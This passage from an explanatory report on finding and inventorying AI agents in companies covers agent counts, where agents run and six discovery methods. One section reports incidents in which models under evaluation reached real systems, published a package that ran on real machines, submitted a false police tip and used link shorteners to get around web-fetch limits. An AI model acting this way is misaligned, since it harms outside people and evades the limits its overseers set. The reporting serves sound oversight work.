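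Responders also have to count installations to find out how far the problem has spread. In CrowdStrike's staged attack, a coding agent loaded a malicious skill, and Columbus reports that a follow-up search found 12 agents that had used it. If those were 12 installations, responders may have to isolate 12 laptops, whereas 12 sessions could all have taken place on one machine.

A team can use different units for different purposes. It could make one inventory entry for each combination of user, device and agent type, list the configurations under that entry, and record sessions and sub-agents only in the logs. The entries would then be stable enough to compare from month to month. Agents B and C need a different kind of entry because neither belongs to a user's device. The team could make one entry for B's service and one for C's setup on the hosted platform. If it publishes a total of all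 these entries, it should say what it counted.

### The company with 18,000 agents

The customer with 18,000 agents and 300 approvals is a Fortune 500 company. It switched on CrowdStrike's discovery feature in August 2026, and the feature found all 18,000 agents on the company's endpoints on the first day. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened his September speech introducing Falcon Guardian with the gap between the two numbers.

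CrowdStrike counted the agents with its own software and chose the example to sell that software. The count comes from a single company, which CrowdStrike did not name. Columbus reports that the agents found included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, but does not say what was counted as one agent.

The ten engineers show how much the missing unit matters. Under Microsoft's rule, each has two agents, so 18,000 agents would mean 9,000 people with similar habits. Counting project configurations gives 30 agents per engineer, so the same total would mean 600 engineers. Counting the agents running in a day gives 36 per engineer, which would mean 500. The first reading seems most likely, given CrowdStrike's description of its inventory. In that case, the finding is roughly that thousands of people at a very large company use coding tools, which is useful to know but not shocking.

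The figure of 300 is even harder to interpret, because a company will often approve a product for a department and leave people to install it. If one of the 300 approvals was for Claude Code, it might cover several thousand of the 18,000 agents. Subtracting 300 from 18,000 gives 17,700 unapproved agents only if both figures use the same unit, and CrowdStrike has published nothing to show that they do. Columbus asked how many of the 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning AI used without the security team's knowledge or approval, but CrowdStrike would not say.

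### Ninety agents per employee

CrowdStrike also told investors in September that companies have about 90 agents for every employee. Columbus wrote that the company attributed the figure to outside research it did not identify, but CrowdStrike's *Investor Briefing* (2026) credits "Addressing the Non-Human Identity Problem: The Blindspot of 2025", from Cyber Security Tribe, a group that publishes and hosts discussions for security chiefs. The slide after the one with "90+ agents" has "Unlimited agents" instead. The briefing states that CrowdStrike has not independently verified data from third parties.

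A non-human identity is an account, key or token that belongs to software instead of a person. Cyber Security Tribe held an online discussion about these identities with Entro Security, a vendor that sells protection for them. In Entro Security's recording, *Non-Human Identities*, the host says that organisations have on average 92 times more non-human identities than human ones, and a speaker says the term covers things like service accounts and tokens.

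CrowdStrike's 90 probably comes from this ratio. If so, the "AI agents" on the slide are accounts and tokens. Most of these credentials could belong to ordinary programs with no model in them, such as a nightly backup. Some agents have several tokens, and others, like agent A, use a person's login and would not add to the count.

The ratio is also old. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) dates the figure of 92 to the first half of 2024 and gives 144 for a year later. Entro gets at least some of its data from its own customers, and its earlier report, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025), warned that this could introduce bias.

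Other vendors have published very different ratios. Veza counted 17 non-human identities per human, according to Teiss' *When your most privileged users aren't people*. Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), based on a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, gives 109 machine identities, including AI agents, per human. Sysdig, a cloud security company, put the ratio at 40,000 to one, according to BetaNews' *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to one* (2025). The highest of these ratios is more than 2,000 times the lowest. A gap that wide must come more from what each vendor decided to count than from differences between companies.

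CrowdStrike's two figures are also hard to reconcile. At 90 agents per employee, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, but Fortune 500 companies typically have thousands. The 18,000 figure covers only endpoints, not agents in the cloud. Even so, the ratio implies 1.8 million agents at a company of 20,000 people, so the endpoint search would have found only 1% of them.

### What surveys count

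Survey respondents report far fewer agents than security software finds. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) gives an average of 12 per organisation. The figure comes from a survey of 1,050 IT leaders, according to CIO Dive. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers and got an average of 28.

The respondents were probably counting products or projects. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Salesforce divided the agents in its survey into 36% bought ready-made, 34% included in a larger platform and 30% built by the companies themselves. These categories describe how companies acquired the software, and an IT leader is more likely to remember 12 purchases and projects than 12 installations.

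Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimates that the average global Fortune 500 company had fewer than 15 agents in 2025 and predicts that it will have more than 150,000 by 2028. The ten engineers alone would have exceeded the 2025 figure under Microsoft's rule, so that figure is very unlikely to be a count of installations, though the 2028 figure could be. Agents have certainly spread since 2025, but some of the predicted ten-thousandfold rise may come from a change in what is counted.

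In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by the vendor Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The survey's announcement acknowledges that the estimates also show confusion about what a truly autonomous agent is.

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of organisations had found at least one unknown agent or workflow in the past year. This result, the Alliance's most quoted, counts organisations, which avoids some of the difficulties of counting agents. It comes from an online survey of 418 IT or security professionals in January 2026. The sponsor, Token Security, sells software for finding agents, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

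In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of enterprises reported discovering agents they hadn't known about. The announcement's headline was that they "have" unknown agents, but the agents were no longer unknown once discovered. Of all respondents, 41% had made such a discovery more than once, so half of those who found an unknown agent did so only once. Outsiders cannot check what respondents counted as an agent or a workflow, or whether the respondents were typical of their industries.

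A bigger limitation is that "at least one" gives little indication of how many. Suppose a company has *n* agents, and the security team has the same independent chance *p* of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 170 agents and a 1% chance of missing each, that comes to 82%. With a 50% chance of missing each, a company needs only two or three agents to reach about the same level. The survey's 82% could therefore reflect large companies that find nearly all their agents or small companies that miss many of theirs.

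Estimates of harm vary just as much. In the survey that Token Security sponsored, 65% of organisations reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published four days earlier and commissioned by another vendor, Zenity, put the figure at 47%. The two surveys may have defined an incident differently or reached different kinds of company.

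It is still reasonable to believe that lists of approved agents are incomplete at most organisations. Token Security's interest in the result is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only an enormous bias would lead four in five respondents to report a rare experience. The figures don't show how incomplete the lists are, and they can't be used to rank organisations. A company that reports 18,000 agents may have counted every installation on its laptops, and it may know more about its agents than a company that reports 12.

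## Where an agent runs: laptop, production cluster, library or hosted platform

Agent A runs on the engineer's laptop, so that is the obvious entry for an inventory's location column. But the model that chooses A's actions runs in a third party's data centre, and the fix A writes goes into the company's code repository and eventually into the live payment service. Disconnecting the laptop from the network would probably stop A. Disconnecting every laptop in the company on a Friday would not prevent agent C from sending its email.

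It helps to split "where is the agent?" into five questions. The answers below assume typical set-ups for the three agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harness run? | In a development container on the laptop | In the support service, on one or more of the cluster's servers | On the platform vendor's servers |
| Where does the model compute? | In the model provider's data centre | In the data centre of a model provider or cloud company | Wherever the platform vendor has arranged |
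| Where do the tools execute? | Mostly in the container, some on remote MCP servers | In the service and the systems it calls | On the vendor's servers and in the ticket system |
| Where do the actions take effect? | In the project's files, the code repository and later the payment service | In the ticket system and on the customer's screen | In the manager's inbox |
| Whose credentials does it use? | The engineer's | The service account's | The finance employee's, through tokens |

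The harness's location mostly determines who can switch the agent off, while the model's location determines who receives the context. The harness sends the whole context on every call, so when B handles the double charge, the model provider receives the customer's complaint three times and the payment records twice. A company that runs an open model on its own servers avoids sending this data to an outside provider, though the model may still be on different machines from the harness.

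Tools are the part of an agent whose location is easiest to get wrong. An MCP server can be a small program on the engineer's laptop or a service on another company's machines, and the difference may be a single line in the agent's settings file. Some model providers also offer a web search tool that they run themselves during a model call, so the harness doesn't carry out the search, and the request to the website comes from the provider's network instead of the company's own.

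Credentials belong in the table, even though they are not a place, because other systems use them to decide what to allow and whose name to log. A change that A makes is logged under the same name whether it comes from a container, a cloud machine or the engineer's home.

### Laptops

A company's IT department usually manages engineers' laptops, but engineers are often allowed to install software themselves. Coding agents come in several forms, and each leaves different traces.

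A command-line agent runs as its own process with the engineer's permissions. When the model generates a command to run the tests, the harness starts another process to run it, and EDR software normally records both processes and which one started the other. The engineer's command history is less useful because it usually contains only commands that somebody typed.

An editor extension runs inside the code editor or one of its helper processes, so the laptop's list of running programs shows the editor but not the extension. A desktop app has its own process but may start MCP servers in the background, often under names such as "node" or "python" that thousands of unrelated programs share.

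Agent A runs in a development container, so what security software on the laptop can record depends on the operating system. On Linux, the processes in a container are ordinary processes with restrictions on what they can reach, so the software can record them. On Windows or a Mac, the container usually runs inside a small Linux virtual machine. Unless the security software has a component for that virtual machine, it may record only that the virtual machine is running.

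The container also only partly separates A from the laptop. Engineers usually share the project folder between the two, so when A edits a file in the container, the file on the laptop changes too. Many also pass their code repository credentials into the container, because A needs them to save its work to the repository.

Many coding agents save a transcript of each session to a folder on the machine where the harness runs. This is the best record of what A did, because it holds both the model's output and the result of each tool call. But it is an ordinary file, which the engineer can delete, as can A if its permissions allow. If A saves the transcript inside the container, rebuilding the container erases it unless someone has set up persistent storage.

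### Build pipelines and remote sandboxes

A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that test and package code whenever somebody changes it. Companies can put a coding agent in one, for example to review each proposed change or to attempt a fix when a test fails. The pipeline typically runs on a machine that exists only for that job.

The engineers who maintain a code repository usually control its pipeline through a settings file stored with the code, so adding an agent can look like adding a spell checker. The agent uses the pipeline's credentials, which often include a short-lived token for the repository and sometimes passwords for other systems. Nobody is present to approve its actions, so a product that requires approval for each change on a laptop has to run without it here. On a public repository, a stranger's comment can start the agent if the engineers have set up the pipeline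 to allow it.

When an agent runs as a pipeline job, the main record by default is the job's log, which the pipeline service keeps for a limited period. The log contains whatever the agent printed, which may be a full list of tool calls or just the word "done". Any transcript the agent saved disappears with the temporary machine.

A remote sandbox is also a temporary machine, but the agent's vendor usually runs it. The agent works there on a copy of the company's code, and the company's EDR software is not installed. The engineer can read the session on the vendor's website, and the repository records any changes sent back to it. The security team may be able to read the session too, depending on the vendor and often on the type of subscription.

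### The production cluster

A platform team usually runs the cluster, while the developers of each service decide what goes into it. The platform team can list every container with its software version and service account. Agent B appears in that list as the support service, which was there before anyone added a model to it.

It is hard to say where B is running at a given moment, even for one conversation. The cluster runs several copies of the service, and a customer's second message may go to a different copy from the first, which then loads the conversation from a database and continues it. Between messages the processes keep running, but no loop is in progress and there is nothing to watch.

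A production cluster produces plenty of records, but most of them don't show what an agent did. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run clusters, records events such as a container starting or failing, but by default it keeps them for only an hour. A service's own log lasts longer if the company copies it to a central store, but it contains only what the developers chose to log. A typical line might record that a request to B arrived at 10:42, succeeded and took nine seconds, without mentioning the three model calls and two tool calls B made in that time.

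### An agent library is not a running agent

A library is code that does nothing until a program loads it, so it is not a place where agents run, though people sometimes describe it as one. B's developers imported one into the support service, but the same library may be in many other parts of the company's code where no agent has ever run.

For an agent to run, a program has to load the library and contain code that uses it to set up an agent. Someone has to release that program, and the program has to run that code with a working key for a model. Any of these steps can be missing.

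Suppose the online shop has 60 code repositories, and nine of them list the library among the packages they need. Three hold abandoned prototypes. Two use the library only in tests, and one lists it because another package requires it. Another holds a service that uses the library only to split long documents into pieces. The remaining two set up agents, but the developers have not switched one of them on for customers. The other is B, the only agent in use in the nine repositories.

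The real number could also be higher than nine, because a developer can write the loop in a few dozen lines without an agent library, using the same kind of web request that any program uses to fetch data. Searching code for the library's name would miss a tenth repository that contained such a loop.

Once B is running, it looks like part of an ordinary application. It appears on the server as a process with a name such as "python" or "java" that accepts web requests. When the model outputs a request to look up a customer's payments, the library calls a function inside that process, so security software has no new process to record. The function may well use the same database connection as the rest of the service, and then the database logs the same account whether the agent or ordinary code made the query.

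B's process connects to a model provider, which is a useful but weak sign that it is an agent. The nightly script that labels tickets makes the same connection, and it is not an agent if it only saves the label. If a company sends all its model calls through an internal gateway, as some do, B's process connects only to another of the company's own servers.

Some libraries, however, start a command-line agent as a separate program and pass messages to it, and an agent with a tool for running commands will start processes wherever it runs. But if a support agent's tools are all functions, the security team has to read the code or ask the developers to find out that the service contains an agent, and the developers may have left the company.

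### Hosted business platforms

The shop cannot install anything on the servers where agent C runs, because they belong to the platform's vendor. An administrator at the shop can usually manage who has an account and which outside services people may connect to the platform. The employee in finance controls C's other settings, including its instructions and schedule. The vendor chooses the model and may switch to another without the employee noticing.

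The information the shop can get about C is spread across several companies' records. The platform's audit log probably shows who signed in and who created something. Vendors differ in how much they keep about each Friday's run, and sometimes only the creator can open the details. The ticket system may show that a connected application read tickets on the employee's authority. The mail system has the message, which looks like any other email from finance to a manager.

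The employee's laptop holds the least evidence of C. Its browser history may cover the afternoon when the employee built C, but the laptop can be switched off when C runs on Fridays.

### Agents that change location during a task

An agent can also move to another machine partway through a task. Suppose the engineer asks A at 15:00 to fix the double charge, and A starts reading the payment code in its container. The full test suite takes two hours, so at 15:20 the engineer has A continue in a cloud session. That session starts on the vendor's machine with a fresh copy of the code and a repository token that the engineer approved months ago. The engineer closes the laptop at 15:30. The cloud session starts two sub-agents, one to look for the same error elsewhere and one to write extra tests. At 17:40 a proposed change appears in the repository.

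The laptop's records stop at 15:30 and show nothing unusual. If somebody decides at 16:00 to stop A, isolating the laptop, a common first response with EDR software, will not help. The responder needs to end the session through the engineer's account with the vendor, or at least cancel the token that lets the session change the repository. Microsoft Defender's list of agents would not show the session, because it covers Windows devices. "The engineer's laptop" is still a reasonable entry for A's location, but the entry should also note that A can start cloud sessions and who can stop them.

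Some products run the harness in the vendor's cloud but carry out the actions in a browser on an employee's laptop, where the employee is already signed in to several systems. Those systems then record the agent's actions as ordinary activity by the employee.

Parts of a task may also run on another company's servers. NIST notes that larger agent systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and these need not share a machine or an owner. If the shop connects B to a delivery company's agent to find missing parcels, that agent does part of B's work on the delivery company's servers with the delivery company's credentials. B's log shows a tool call and a reply, much as it would for a database query. The delivery company's agent may call services the shop has never heard of, and the shop can follow the work there only if both companies have agreed to share an identifier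 for it.

### Where the actions occur

In its January 2026 notice, NIST defines an agent's deployment environments as "locations where the system's actions take place". It treats hosting context separately, as whether the components are on the company's premises, in the cloud or at the edge (on devices close to where data is produced or used). C's hosting context is the vendor's cloud, and its deployment environments are the ticket system and the manager's inbox.

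Most engineers use "deployed" differently. A developer asked where B is deployed will name the cluster, because that is where it is installed. In NIST's sense, B is deployed in the ticket system, the payment records and a window on the screen of anyone who writes in. A security team that sends out a questionnaire should probably avoid the word "deployed" and ask "what can it change, and where?"

NIST also asked whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet "or in otherwise unbounded environments", and how to track the volume of their traffic. An agent with an unrestricted web-browsing tool is in such an environment even if its harness runs in a locked-down container. The container limits what the agent can do to its host machine, but not what it can send to a website unless someone also restricts the network.

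In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment, so the faulty setting was on systems that another company had built.

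The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. This was a sensible precaution and seems to have worked, but it did not protect organisations outside Anthropic. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, which would have been harmless on a sealed network. In another, a model published a software package online, and Anthropic found that it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model had not picked those systems, so even a complete list of the addresses it contacted would have left out some of the systems it affected.

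The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment, knew until July that the machines were online. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, which suggests that the evidence was not hard to find. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything either.

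That first review covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic reported that the review had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigator, and they included a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs of sub-agents, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged and found no further incident as serious. The second search was much more reliable because it looked for evidence of a connection in the transcripts, instead of starting from a list of runs that people thought were connected.

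The models' own accounts of where they were did not help much. One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. Another repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what the models believed. In September, it said that its claims had been too strong, and that the reasoning was biased towards concluding that the network was simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The software would have missed the second model's case because it relied on what the model had written and also classed the environment as simulated. A security team should therefore use network records and settings to establish where an agent is running, and treat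 anything the agent writes about its location as a guess.

Knowing that an agent has internet access does not make it safe. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

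Another of Anthropic's cases involved real webpages rather than simulations. In July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip there, claiming to remember somebody near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

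Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, on 28 September, and another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, but they had held a copy the whole time. After hearing from Anthropic, they found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic must have had a record too, since it found the tip before it contacted the police. Evidence therefore existed both where the agent ran and where its action took effect, but for ten weeks nobody at either end had a reason to look for it.

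The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of them on websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. In some cases, models used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches webpages. A shortened link redirects to another address, so restricting which addresses an agent may request does not by itself control where the request ends up.

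*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The online shop could ask C's vendor for a similar restriction, because C needs only the ticket system and one mailbox. Restricting A would be harder, because it has to download packages and read documentation from all over the internet. The shop would have to list the sites A may reach and update the list whenever an engineer needed another site.

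## How tools search for agents, and what each method misses

Agent A leaves settings files on a laptop, agent B appears in the company's code, and agent C exists mainly as a record on a vendor's website. A security team that looks in only one of these places will miss at least one agent. Discovery, the search for unreported agents, relies on six main kinds of evidence. Several products combine more than one kind.

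### Files and processes on endpoints

Software on a laptop can find agents by monitoring for activity it recognises or by reading the settings files that agents create. Microsoft Defender monitors activity and, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available*, lists each supported agent with its version, vendor, process, device and user account. It also lists the MCP servers in the agent's settings, sometimes with the command that starts them. CrowdStrike also searched endpoints when it found 18,000 agents at one customer, using a feature that Columbus reports was part of its existing sensor.

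Defender finds only the agents on Microsoft's list. The feature was a Windows preview in June 2026, and the finished version, released on 29 October, also covers macOS. The list includes command-line agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, desktop apps such as ChatGPT Desktop, code editors with built-in agents, such as Cursor, and VS Code extensions. It also includes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and several related agents. In October, Microsoft put the total at more than 50 "agents and MCP servers". Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) puts it at more than 60 local agents by 17 November, though the two totals may not count the same things. The list probably covers most of the agents that engineers install, but not a harness that an engineer has just written.

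Some other Microsoft features support fewer agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists four that work with Defender's runtime protection, which inspects what an agent is doing and can block it. Microsoft said that in August a separate "Shadow AI" page for Microsoft 365 administrators could detect seven agents and block one of them. Because "support" for an agent could mean finding, inspecting or blocking it, it would help buyers to ask which Microsoft means.

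In June, Microsoft also required Defender Antivirus to be running in active mode on the laptop, which it may not be if the company uses another antivirus product. Discovery needs a Defender Plan 2 licence too. Digital Matters could not establish whether discovery works with the Defender edition in Microsoft's small-business subscription, and advises those customers to assume that it doesn't.

Other vendors' products cover different operating systems. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a promotional article, says Bitdefender's product recognises more than 50 agents and 70,000 skills, but only on Windows. *Tanium launches AgentSight to govern AI tools on endpoints* (Sugue, 2026) describes a product that also covers Linux.

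GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, looks for agents by reading settings files. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a scheduled scan that runs on each laptop and reports which agents it finds and which MCP servers they use. The scan also collects the email address on the agent's subscription, which shows whether an engineer is using a company or personal account. An optional setting reconstructs past MCP tool calls from transcripts on the laptop, so the security team can see some of what an agent did before monitoring began. However, a settings file shows only that somebody configured an agent, and that person may have tried it once and never opened it again.

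A company's list of installed programs is a poor substitute for either approach. Microsoft's device management product, Intune, records only conventional Windows programs and Windows Store apps, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*. It misses code editor extensions and agents that engineers downloaded as a single file or through npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages.

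Endpoint searches also list software that is not an agent. Defender's list includes Ollama Desktop, which runs models on the laptop. If somebody uses it only to ask questions, it has no tools and changes nothing outside itself. Magertron's *We Are AI-Enabled*, an essay on finding MCP servers, suggests looking for processes with "mcp" in the command that started them. This takes little effort and probably works well, but it would also catch an unrelated program with those letters in a folder name.

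It is harder to tell whether an agent's activity is dangerous than to find the agent. Elastic, which sells security software, examined a Mac on which an engineer was using Claude Code in July 2026. Processes running under Claude Code had logged in to a web application at a temporary public address, opened a connection that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed a background job to keep the connection alive. Elastic could not tell from the records whether this was the work of an intruder or of an engineer who wanted to check a private dashboard from home. One of Elastic's rules also fired when an AI tool started any other process, including "git status", a command that lists changed files. Even a false alarm like this helps with discovery, because it shows that there is an agent on the machine.

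Endpoint searches cover only machines that run the search software, so they miss personal laptops, C's platform and usually the production cluster. They may also miss agent A, because Defender on Windows and macOS may record only the virtual machine that A's container runs in. A scan of settings files could still find A if its settings are in the shared project folder.

### Network traffic to model providers

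The harness has to contact a provider on every trip round the loop, unless the model runs on the company's own machines. The company can record these connections on each laptop or with a proxy, a server that its internet traffic passes through. It can then compare the destinations with a list of known AI services. Data443, which sells a gateway for model calls, publishes a list of the addresses that 12 providers use.

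Microsoft's Global Secure Access compares traffic with its catalogue of AI applications, model providers and hosted MCP servers. It can attribute a connection to a user, device and process, which is a big advantage over a record of only the laptop's network address. The agent discovery feature is still in preview, and Microsoft says it works for local agents only where the company has installed the client. Cloudflare instead uses a proxy that staff can reach from anywhere. The first step in Cloudflare's *Unmasking the Unseen* is to send the company's traffic through this proxy, and the search can cover only traffic that passes through it.

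The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) explains to staff how to use Cloudflare's records to find out which AI tools people use, who uses them and how much data they upload and download.

None of this proves that an agent is present, because the nightly script and an engineer trying out a prompt may connect to the same provider as agent B. Request size is a weak clue, since requests grow during an agent's task but also during a person's long chat with a model. To confirm that there is an agent, somebody still has to check the machine or ask its owner.

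A network search misses agents whose models run locally and agents whose provider is too new or too small to be in the catalogue. Its results also depend on where the company records its traffic. The production cluster often has its own route to the internet, so a client on the laptops would never record B's connections. C's connections start on the platform vendor's servers and do not cross the shop's network. The shop's records could show, at most, that somebody in finance visited the platform's website.

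### Access grants and login records

When the employee in finance built C, the platform asked for permission to read the support tickets, and the employee clicked "allow". The ticket system then issued the platform an access token. This arrangement is called an OAuth grant, after the standard most web services use for it. The ticket system keeps a list of these grants, which an administrator can usually read.

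Okta says its browser plugin records grants and unapproved AI applications on the browsers that a company manages. The plugin would miss a grant that the employee makes on a home computer, although the ticket system would still have its own record.

The plugin is only one of four sources in Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents*:

| Source | What Okta gets from it |
|---|---|
| Okta's browser plugin | Unapproved AI used through a browser |
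| CrowdStrike Falcon | Agents and MCP servers on laptops |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Agents that people built on that platform |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Agents that people built on that platform |

Okta's announcement also names Amazon's Bedrock and AgentCore platforms. Okta is an identity company, but it gets much of its list of agents from other companies' records. It has no endpoint search of its own yet, and the CrowdStrike connection is in early access. Okta plans to use its login app, Okta Verify, as the next source, so that customers will not need a particular EDR product.

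Most grants have nothing to do with agents. Calendar apps and document converters request access in the same way as C's platform, and an old grant may outlast the program that used it, so a reviewer has to recognise which names belong to agent platforms. Even a correct match identifies only the platform, not the agent. If the finance employee built four more agents over the same connection to the ticket system, the list might still contain one grant.

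Login records are even weaker for finding A, because they may not separate its requests from the engineer's. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes the same problem. B has its own service account, but nothing about the account shows that the program behind it contains a model.

### Administration interfaces of cloud and business platforms

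A platform for building agents has to keep a list of them in order to run them. An administrator can look at this list, and a discovery product can copy it automatically. Microsoft's Agent 365 copies the lists from outside platforms as well as Microsoft's own. An administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 then copies in each agent with its owner, its tools and where it was created (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's announcement names 11 outside platforms, including Salesforce Agentforce, Google Vertex AI and ServiceNow, though what Agent 365 can do varies between them.

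For hosted agents, this is the best evidence available, because it comes from the system that runs them. Of the six methods, only this one is likely to give C its own entry with the employee's name.

This method works only if the security team knows about the platform and has the rights to connect it to the discovery product. If somebody in finance bought C's platform with a department credit card, no connection exists, and the team might first learn of the platform from a grant or a network record. The discovery product also has to support the platform, and Okta's documentation lists far fewer platforms than Microsoft's announcement does.

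Scalzi, who works for Compass Security rather than Microsoft, notes that Defender's sources leave out Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot. Microsoft runs these assistants itself, so they do not count as customer-built agents, and their activity goes into another Microsoft product's audit records. A team that treats Defender's list as complete would miss what may be the company's most widely used assistant.

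Tools can also count too many agents, because platforms list whatever they call an agent, which can include abandoned drafts, test copies and fixed workflows that only summarise text for their creator. The drafts do little harm on an inventory, but a team should remove them before comparing monthly totals.

### Scans of code and dependencies

A code scan checks each program's list of dependencies, the packages it needs, for agent libraries. It is the most direct way to find B before anyone has noticed its traffic. It also produces false leads, since nine of the shop's repositories listed the library but only one held an agent in use. The scan misses any agent loop that a developer wrote by hand.

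A more thorough scan also looks for related software. Levine and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog give the example of LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to model providers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. A company could have identified which of its applications were at risk from a record of their dependencies and versions, but not from a record of only the models it used. However, LiteLLM is not an agent library, so finding it in a program shows only that the program probably calls a model.

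Code repositories can also contain settings for coding agents, which engineers save with a project so that colleagues get the same setup. GitGuardian counted 24,008 different secrets, such as passwords and keys, in public MCP settings files in 2025. A settings file in the payment project would suggest that somebody uses an agent there, but wouldn't show who uses it or on how many laptops.

A scan can't find C, because the employee built it in a browser and the shop has no code for it. It also can't find agents inside software the shop buys. A scan covers only the repositories it can open, and a prototype on somebody's laptop may never reach a repository.

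### Logs of model gateways

Some companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a service that passes each request to the provider and logs it. The log usually shows which key the call used and which model answered, and it may contain the full text.

If the log includes the text of requests, it gives clearer evidence of an agent than the other methods do. A request from a harness normally lists the tools the model can call, and later requests include the tools' results. B therefore appears as a series of requests that list tools, while the nightly script sends one request per ticket, with no tools. But the log cannot separate programs that share a key, so five small agents may look like one busy agent. A test suite may also look like an agent in use.

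The main weakness of a gateway is that programs can call a provider without going through it. Using its own discovery product, Datadog found that some of its teams' agents and other applications sent requests directly to providers such as OpenAI. Levine and colleagues conclude that an inventory made only from gateway traffic would have missed these applications. They are promoting the product, but the finding is believable because a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own controls. They do not say how many applications they found, so the finding does not show how much a gateway typically misses.

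Data443 recommends closing the gap by blocking direct calls to providers at the proxy and recording each attempt. The record of blocked calls then gives the security team another way to find agents. This would work well for programs on the cluster, if their traffic goes through the proxy. On the engineers' laptops, it would also stop any coding agent that connects directly to its vendor, possibly including A, so the shop would have to reconfigure those agents first or exempt them.

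### Agents A, B and C under the six methods

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint files and processes | Probably, though the container may hide it | No, unless the servers run the search too | No |
| Network traffic | Yes, as a laptop that contacts a model provider | Only if the search covers the cluster's traffic | No |
| Access grants and logins | No, since it uses the engineer's login | As a service account like any other | Yes, as a grant to the platform |
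| Administration interfaces | Perhaps as a seat on the vendor's page | No | Yes, if someone has connected the platform |
| Code and dependency scans | Perhaps, from settings saved with a project | Yes | No |
| Model gateway logs | Only if it uses the gateway | Yes, if it uses the gateway | No |

These entries assume the typical set-ups described earlier. With luck, the shop could find all three agents using two methods, such as a network search that covers the cluster and a connection to C's platform. But the network search would show only two unexplained connections to a model provider, and the shop would need the laptop's records and the code to identify them.

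### The dispute over where to search

Companies that sell these products disagree about where a security team should start, and each tends to recommend the place where its own product operates.

The argument for searching endpoints is that people and agents work there. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, from the newsletter softwareanalyst, says the endpoint is "becoming the primary enforcement point for AI" because prompts, tool calls and browser actions increasingly happen there. It says existing EDR software is not enough, because EDR records give only a partial view of extensions and plugins. It recommends a new category of product and says the newsletter worked closely with companies that sell such products. Bitdefender, which sells endpoint protection, argues that when models and MCP servers run on the laptop itself, a website filter "does not see them at all".

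A gateway, such as the one Data443 sells, is meant to route every model call through one point, where the company can record it, remove sensitive data or refuse it. The gateway only has to recognise the call to a model, not each agent product, and it works the same way for laptops and servers. But the company must be able to force the calls through it, which Datadog had not managed to do with its own applications. A gateway also misses C, whose model calls belong to somebody else.

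Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents in the same list as employees and service accounts. The identity system is a natural place to restrict what agents can reach, but it is less convincing as a way to find them. Okta concedes that traditional identity tracking tools "simply miss them".

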